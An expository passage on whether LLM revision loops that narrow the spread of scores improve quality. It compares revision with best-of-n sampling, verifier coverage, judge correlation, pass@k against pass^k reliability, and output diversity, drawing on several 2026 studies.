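A stronger model that revises a weaker model's draft may ignore the draft and solve the problem itself. Ning and colleagues separated these possibilities with four conditions. Let $x_1$ be the accuracy of the first model's draft, $x_2$ the accuracy after a second model revises it, and $x_3$ the accuracy when the second model sees only the question. In the fourth condition, $x_4$, the second model gets the same revision prompt as in $x_2$ but with an empty template in place of the draft. The gain from revision then splits into three parts:

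$$x_2 - x_1 = (x_3 - x_1) + (x_4 - x_3) + (x_2 - x_4)$$

The first part is the gain from having the second model solve the problem, the second is the effect of the revision prompt and template, and the third is the effect of what the draft actually contained. These are the accuracies when Gemini 3 Flash revised drafts by GPT-4o-mini:

| Task | Draft ($x_1$) | Revised draft ($x_2$) | Question only ($x_3$) | Empty draft ($x_4$) |
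|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 33.3% | 87.4% | 89.9% | 90.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 11.3% | 37.5% | 41.7% | 39.9% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 28.5% | 78.1% | 43.1% | 86.0% |

On GPQA, revision appears to have corrected most of the errors, with a gain of 54 points. But Gemini did slightly better without the drafts, so there is no sign that their content helped. On the programming problems, Gemini did much better with the empty template than with the question alone, perhaps because the template prompted it to write complete programs that handled input and output properly. The real drafts lowered accuracy by 7.9 points compared with the template.

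A good draft did help a weak reviser. GPT-4o-mini got 57.6% of GPQA questions right when it revised Gemini's answers, compared with 30.8% when it revised an empty template. But 89.9% of Gemini's answers were right before revision, so GPT-4o-mini made many correct answers wrong.

In the linear model of scores, solving a problem again corresponds to $b = 0$, so the spread after revision is the spread of the second model's own answers. It may be narrower or wider than the first model's, but it doesn't show whether the second model found and corrected the errors in the drafts. Ning and colleagues tested revision by a different model, so their figures don't show how often a model solves the problem again when it revises its own work.

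### What a verifier leaves unchecked

If the team has a verifier and nearly every revised output passes, the results are uniform and the mean is high. This rules out a collapse in whatever the verifier checks, but the outputs can still contain errors it doesn't check for.

*Reasoning without Gold Standards* (Xu, Quan and Freitas, 2026) studies this problem in autoformalisation, the translation of an ordinary-language argument into a formal language that a computer can check. A proof checker can establish that the formal conclusion follows from the formal premises, but not that the translation means the same as the original.

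DeepSeek-V4-Flash translated each argument and revised the translation up to five times. Eight checks guided the revisions. Some used the proof checker's output, and others used assessments from a judge model, GPT-5.4-mini. The table shows the results for ProofNet, a set of undergraduate mathematics problems, and e-SNLI, a set of everyday inferences.

| Final outputs | ProofNet | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
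| Accepted by the proof checker | 91.4% | 99.7% |
| Accepted and faithful to the original | 75.6% | 63.3% |
| Passed all eight checks | 81.0% | 50.3% |
| Passed all eight checks but wrong | 9.0% | 10.7% |

On e-SNLI, the proof checker's results had a variance of only 0.003, but more than a third of the outputs failed the stricter standard. Adding opinion-based checks reduced the problem, but 11% of the ProofNet outputs and 21% of the e-SNLI outputs that passed all eight checks were still wrong.

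In one case, the loop tried to repair a gap in the reasoning by adding a premise, absent from the original argument, that something was human. The judge missed the addition because the premise was plausible, and the proof checker could not flag it.

Xu and colleagues used another model judge to decide whether a translation was faithful, and on e-SNLI it agreed with human annotators only 70% of the time. However, the human annotations support the same conclusion. In the sample that people checked, 52% of the final e-SNLI outputs were correct. Revision had fixed 16% of the problems and broken 8%, even though the loop never kept a version that did worse with the proof checker.

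### When narrowing does carry information

Narrowing is evidence of correctness when the team has some other reason to think the drafts are converging on a right answer. Suppose twenty answers to a yes-or-no question are split 14 to 6 before revision and 19 to 1 afterwards. If the team knows from similar questions that the majority is usually right, accuracy has probably risen from 70% to 95%, but if the majority is usually wrong on such questions, it has probably fallen from 30% to 5%.

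For numerical answers, the team needs some way to check for bias. In the earlier example, the revised estimates had a mean of 85 and an SD of 2, so comparing just one of them with the true value of 100 would reveal most of the shared error. Checking one first draft would reveal much less about the group, because those estimates had an SD of 12.

Agreement between models that worked separately can be much stronger evidence than agreement within one model. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Suppose that when Qwen's consistent answer is right, Llama consistently gives the same answer 80% of the time. Agreement between the two would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.096, or about 8, and raise a 50% estimate that Qwen's answer is right to 89%.

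The 80% is an assumption, and models may share more errors on harder questions. Ding found that GPT models and at least the smaller Claude models chose the same wrong GPQA answers more often than chance would predict. The second model also has to work without seeing the first one's answer. Otherwise it may agree because of the draft, as GPT-4o-mini probably did for some of the answers it took from Gemini.

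Reliable feedback from outside the model also makes narrowing more informative, because it separates errors from harmless differences. Tao and colleagues told their models only whether each mathematics answer was right or wrong. The models then kept at least 97% of their right answers and corrected 17% to 41% of their wrong ones. Picking at random from the other three options would have corrected 33% of the wrong answers, so for some models the feedback helped mainly by protecting right answers. If a revision loop with such feedback narrows the spread, it is probably because wrong answers became right.

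A team that wants to rely on narrowing in other cases can measure the likelihood ratio of narrowing on similar tasks that have an answer key. The team would need a ratio of 9 to move from 50% to 90% confidence that revision had helped. If narrowing were as informative as agreement was in the best GPQA result, the ratio would be 1.9 and the team's confidence would rise to about 65%.

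## When a narrower spread is useful and when it is a loss

A user may want a narrow spread of scores for its own sake, whatever it indicates about correctness. Suppose first drafts for a prompt have a mean score of 60 and an SD of 10, while revised drafts have a mean of 66 and an SD of 3. If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, a single draft has these chances of reaching various levels:

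| Score of one draft | First draft | Revised draft |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 16% | Almost 0 |
| At least 60 | 50% | 98% |
| At least 70 | 16% | 9% |
| At least 80 | 2% | Almost 0 |

Revision is clearly better for a company that sends automated replies and can accept any that score above 50, because it cuts the share of unacceptable replies from about one in six to almost none. But someone who enters one poem in a competition and needs an 80 to win has a better chance with a first draft. Revised drafts are more likely than first drafts to reach any score below about 68.6, but less likely to reach any score above it.

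### Choosing the best of several drafts

A wide spread is worth more to a user who can sample several drafts and choose among them. In best-of-n, a selector scores $n$ outputs and the user keeps the one with the highest score. Let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and SD of the drafts' true quality, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between true quality and the selector's scores. Let $h_n$ be the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and SD 1, which is 1.03 for 4 draws and 1.77 for 16. The expected quality of the chosen draft is then

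$$\mu + \rho\,\sigma\,h_n$$

A perfect selector has $\rho = 1$. The table compares it with a weak one.

| Samples | First drafts, $\rho = 1$ | Revised drafts, $\rho = 1$ | First drafts, $\rho = 0.3$ | Revised drafts, $\rho = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 66 | 60 | 66 |
| 2 | 65.6 | 67.7 | 61.7 | 66.5 |
| 4 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 63.1 | 66.9 |
| 16 | 77.7 | 71.3 | 65.3 | 67.6 |
| 64 | 83.4 | 73.0 | 67.0 | 68.1 |

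With a perfect selector, first drafts and revised drafts are almost level at three samples, and first drafts lead at four or more. With the weak selector, revised drafts still lead at 64 samples, and first drafts would need about 280 to catch up. For 16 samples, the break-even correlation is about 0.49.

The formula assumes that the drafts are independent, that quality and selector scores are jointly normal, and that $\rho$ is the same for first and revised drafts. It also does not include the compute used for revising.

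Measured correlations fall on both sides of the break-even point. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* compared judges' scores with reference ratings for several answers to the same prompt. The correlation was 0.27 for GPT-5 and, on a smaller sample, 0.70 for GPT-5.2. With 16 samples, a selector with GPT-5's correlation would get 64.8 from the first drafts and 67.4 from the revised ones. A selector with GPT-5.2's correlation would get 72.4 from the first drafts and 69.7 from the revised ones.

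The formula implies that a selector achieves a share $\rho$ of the improvement that perfect selection would bring over a random choice. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* found shares of 21% for GPT-5 and 69% for GPT-5.2 in best-of-4, both close to the prediction.

However, most of those answers came from different models or system prompts. In a pilot on 24 prompts, where one model wrote all four answers, the judge achieved only 2% of the possible improvement. In the main experiment, adding a deliberately bad answer raised GPT-5's share from 21% to 67%. Similar drafts are probably harder to choose between, so $\rho$ may fall when revision narrows the spread.

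Equally large selector errors in both groups would help the first drafts in the comparison. Suppose the selector's score is a draft's true quality plus an error with an SD of 10.2. The correlation between score and quality is then 0.70 among the first drafts but only 0.28 among the revised ones. Best-of-16 gives 72.4 for first drafts and 67.5 for revised drafts, a wider gap than before. With equally large errors, first drafts need a correlation of only about 0.38 to break even.

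### Selectors that fail at the top

A correlation can also hide errors at the top of the selector's ranking. *Whether or Where?* (2026) shows that a selector affects the expected result of best-of-n only through the average quality of outputs at each score rank. The formula with $\rho$ assumes that this average rises with the score. If the highest scores tend to go to bad outputs, taking more samples eventually makes the result worse.

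Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analysed this for answers that are either right or wrong. Suppose the selector gives right answers a mean score of 70 with an SD of 8, and wrong answers a mean of 60 with an SD of 12. Among a few samples, the highest score usually belongs to a right answer if there is one. Among very many, it almost always belongs to a wrong one, because the scores of wrong answers spread further. With subscripts $c$ for correct answers and $w$ for wrong ones, Yano and colleagues estimate that the highest wrong score catches up with the highest right score after about $n^{\star}$ samples, where

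$$\ln n^{\star} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^2$$

In this example, $n^{\star}$ is about 23. If the wrong answers' scores had an SD of 10 instead of 12, it would be about 270,000. The estimate is rough and ignores how many of the answers are right, but it shows that a narrower spread in the wrong answers' scores can make best-of-n safer.

### Revising and sampling at the same cost

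One draft with three rounds of critique and revision takes seven model calls, which could instead produce seven first drafts. In the example, a perfect selector would get an expected 73.5 from seven first drafts, compared with 66 for one revised draft. Even ignoring the work of selection, seven drafts would be a better use of the calls only if the selector's correlation with quality were at least 0.44.

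*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared revision with sampling several answers and taking the most common one. It tested both approaches on mathematics problems and counted every token the models generated. With the same number of tokens, Self-Refine and another method that made the model reflect and retry both did worse than taking the most common answer. With the largest model, which had 7 billion parameters, they trailed by 3.6 to 10.1 percentage points.

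Mirzaei also had each model choose the best of its own eight answers. Taking the most common of the same eight answers instead scored 8.0 and 11.3 points higher on the two benchmarks for the smallest model, but only 2.0 and 1.3 points higher for the largest, and those smaller gaps could be chance. All the models were small and from the older Qwen2.5 family, so a current model might select or revise much better.

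Training can reverse the result. *PAG* (2025) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to check and correct its own work. Sampling eight solutions, revising each once and taking a vote gave better results on mathematics problems than unrevised sampling with four times the budget. Revision presumably helped because it corrected many errors and spoiled few right answers, as the two-state model would predict.

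Translation gives a more direct comparison of a revised output with the best of many first drafts. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *Ladders in Chaos*, had three models translate English texts into six languages. In one set-up, the model produced 30 independent translations. In another, it produced a chain of 30 versions by repeatedly trying to improve on its earlier ones. A scoring model then chose one translation from each set. These are the results for Qwen3-32B on COMET, an automatic measure that compares translations with human ones and gives higher scores to better ones:

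| Procedure | COMET score |
|---|---|
| First translation | 81.3 |
| After one revision | 82.1 |
| After two revisions | 82.1 |
| Best of 30 independent translations | 83.5 |
| Best of 30 versions in a chain | 83.3 |
| Best of 30 versions, with less of the history in view | 83.7 |

Choosing among 30 translations improved the score more than one or two revisions did, but took much more computation. Candidates from the chain and independent translations scored similarly on COMET, and the chain did better on another measure. Human annotators found the translations chosen from the chain more fluent and better in style, and those chosen from the independent set more accurate.

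The versions in a revision chain need not be more alike than independent samples. In small sets, Wu and colleagues found fewer exact repetitions in the chain than among independent translations, but the model repeated itself more often later in the chain. Keeping the early versions as candidates may therefore provide some of the benefit of revision without losing variety.

### When every output has to be acceptable

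Best-of-n doesn't help users who have to rely on every output. If a company sends out 16 first drafts from the opening example without checking them, there is a 6% chance that all of them score at least 50. If it sends out 16 revised drafts instead, all of them will almost certainly score at least 50. The worst of the 16 would score about 42 on average without revision and 61 with it.

Tests of AI agents often measure this need separately. *Claw-Eval* (2026) defines pass@k as the share of tasks on which the best of $k$ runs passes, and pass^k as the share on which even the worst run passes. Two agents with the same average can have very different results:

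| | Average pass rate | At least one pass in 8 runs | All 8 runs pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes half the tasks and always fails the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Has a 50% chance of passing any task on any run | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |

The second agent is better for a user with a verifier, because at least one of eight runs almost always gives a usable result. A user who can't check the output is better off using the first agent, and only for tasks it can do.

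Real models also differ in this way. On the auditing tasks in *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), Kimi K3 passed 29% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 28%, but the chance of passing all eight of eight runs was 0% for Kimi and 18% for Gemini. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best single-run pass rate, at 69%. Its chance of passing at least one of eight runs was 87%, and its chance of passing all eight was 44%.

The best model for one kind of user may be a poor choice for another. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested models on business workflows, with 20 attempts at each task. Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 94% of tasks, the highest share of any model, but succeeded in all 20 attempts on only 18%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest share of tasks with 20 successes, at 48%. GPT-6 Astra was second on that measure but fifth by average pass rate.

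These figures compare models, so they don't show how much consistency revision would add, but they illustrate why someone might accept a lower maximum for more consistency. That trade is worthwhile only if the narrower range of scores lies above the user's minimum. If the revised drafts had a mean of 45 and an SD of 3, only about 5% of them would reach 50, compared with 84% of the first drafts.

### When the outputs have to differ

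For some tasks, several good outputs are more useful if they differ. A laboratory that wants ten research proposals gains little from ten versions of the same one, even if each would score highly. Revision can reduce variety in content, although first drafts for open-ended requests are often already similar.

In *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation*, Micah Zhang (2026) compared ways of refining research ideas. A small Qwen model wrote 16 ideas on each of ten topics. Each method then produced a final set of 50 from these, and Zhang repeated the experiment ten times. The same model scored the ideas. Zhang counted ideas with at least 6 points as strong and ideas with nearly identical embeddings as duplicates.

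| Method | Average score | Duplicates | Strong ideas without duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refinement | 3.9 | 2% | 0 |
| Refine every idea in the final set | 6.4 | 24% | 21.8 |
| Refine four random ideas per topic | 6.0 | 19% | 22.2 |
| Refine four varied ideas per topic | 6.2 | 17% | 23.7 |

Refining everything gave the highest average score but the most duplicates. Choosing varied ideas to refine produced 1.9 more strong, distinct ideas (95% interval 0.2 to 3.6) and used about 9% fewer tokens than refining everything. The advantage of choosing varied ideas over refining random ones could be due to chance.

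Refinement made a much larger difference than the choice of which ideas to refine. Without refinement, no idea in the final sets counted as strong. Ranking the unrefined ideas and keeping the top ones gave a lower average score (2.7) than not selecting at all, so the selector may have missed good drafts.

Some of the gain from refinement may come from the rubric, which rewarded the same details that the refinement prompt instructed the model to strengthen, such as a named dataset and baseline. Four models from other families also rated the refined ideas higher, by about 1.6 points on a 9-point scale, and gave the highest average score to the method that refined every idea. The reasons to refine fewer ideas are therefore greater variety and less compute, not higher quality in each idea.

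Variety can also decline late in a loop while quality ratings are still rising. In *Enhancing Research Idea Generation through Combinatorial Innovation and Multi-Agent Iterative Search Strategies*, Chen and Zhang (2026) had teams of two to eight AI agents develop research ideas over three rounds, searching the literature in each. The share of ideas without a near-duplicate peaked in the second round, while the share that a model judged high quality rose throughout. But the number of ideas also grew, from 568 in the first round to 803 in the third. An idea is more likely to have a near-duplicate in a larger collection, so the late decline may have little to do with revision.

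One idea that Chen and Zhang traced in detail gives better evidence that revision kept the ideas on an established path. They counted technical terms, such as names of methods and datasets. The share of terms that came from the previous version of the idea rose from 12% in the first round to 43% in the second and 78% in the third, even though the agents kept retrieving new papers.

Chen and Zhang also compared 402 of the final ideas with ideas from papers that a leading machine learning conference had rejected. A model judged each idea in five pairings. The generated ideas averaged 2.69 wins with an SD of 0.82, and the rejected papers' ideas averaged 2.31 with an SD of 1.62. As in the opening example, the group with the higher mean had the narrower spread. If the wins were roughly normally distributed, about 9% of the rejected papers' ideas would have won all five pairings, compared with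 about 1% of the generated ones. But Chen and Zhang had already removed the weakest generated ideas, which would narrow their spread.

In some tasks, different outputs can be combined. In *Report2Alpha-Bench*, Zhang, Yang and Meng (2026) had four models each read a broker's report and spend seven rounds writing and improving "factors", formulas that score stocks to predict their returns. The models saw results for 2022 and 2023 only. A fixed rule was then used to choose a pool of factors from all the rounds, and the pool was tested on data from 2024 and 2025.

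Combining different factors helps because their errors partly cancel out. A common measure of an investment signal is the Sharpe ratio, its average return divided by the volatility of that return. If $k$ equally volatile signals each have a Sharpe ratio of $S$ and every pair has a correlation of $r$, their average has a Sharpe ratio of

$$S\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}}$$

Five signals with a ratio of 2 each would reach 3.0 together if their correlation were 0.3, but only 2.4 if it were 0.6.

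Across the 28 runs, the similarity of the factors within a round had a rank correlation of −0.43 with the pool's final score, so runs with more varied ideas tended to do better. The benchmark's rules partly create this link, because a factor could enter the pool only if its correlation with every factor already there was below 0.6. Other differences between the models could also explain it. The two GPT models had the most varied ideas and the highest scores, and may simply be better at this research. With four models and one run per report, the study can't separate these explanations.

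On one report, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash kept adjusting the parameters of its best early approach, and none of its factors was good enough for the pool. GPT-6.1 Sol instead removed parts of the original method one at a time. Some made no difference, and it switched to an idea based on price movements within the day. Three of its factors entered the pool, which scored 82 out of 100.

Repeated revision did not prevent variety in that experiment. Of the 106 factors in all the pools, 90 came from the six rounds after the first. The models had test results to respond to in each round, and they were instructed to propose competing explanations and avoid chasing the single best score.
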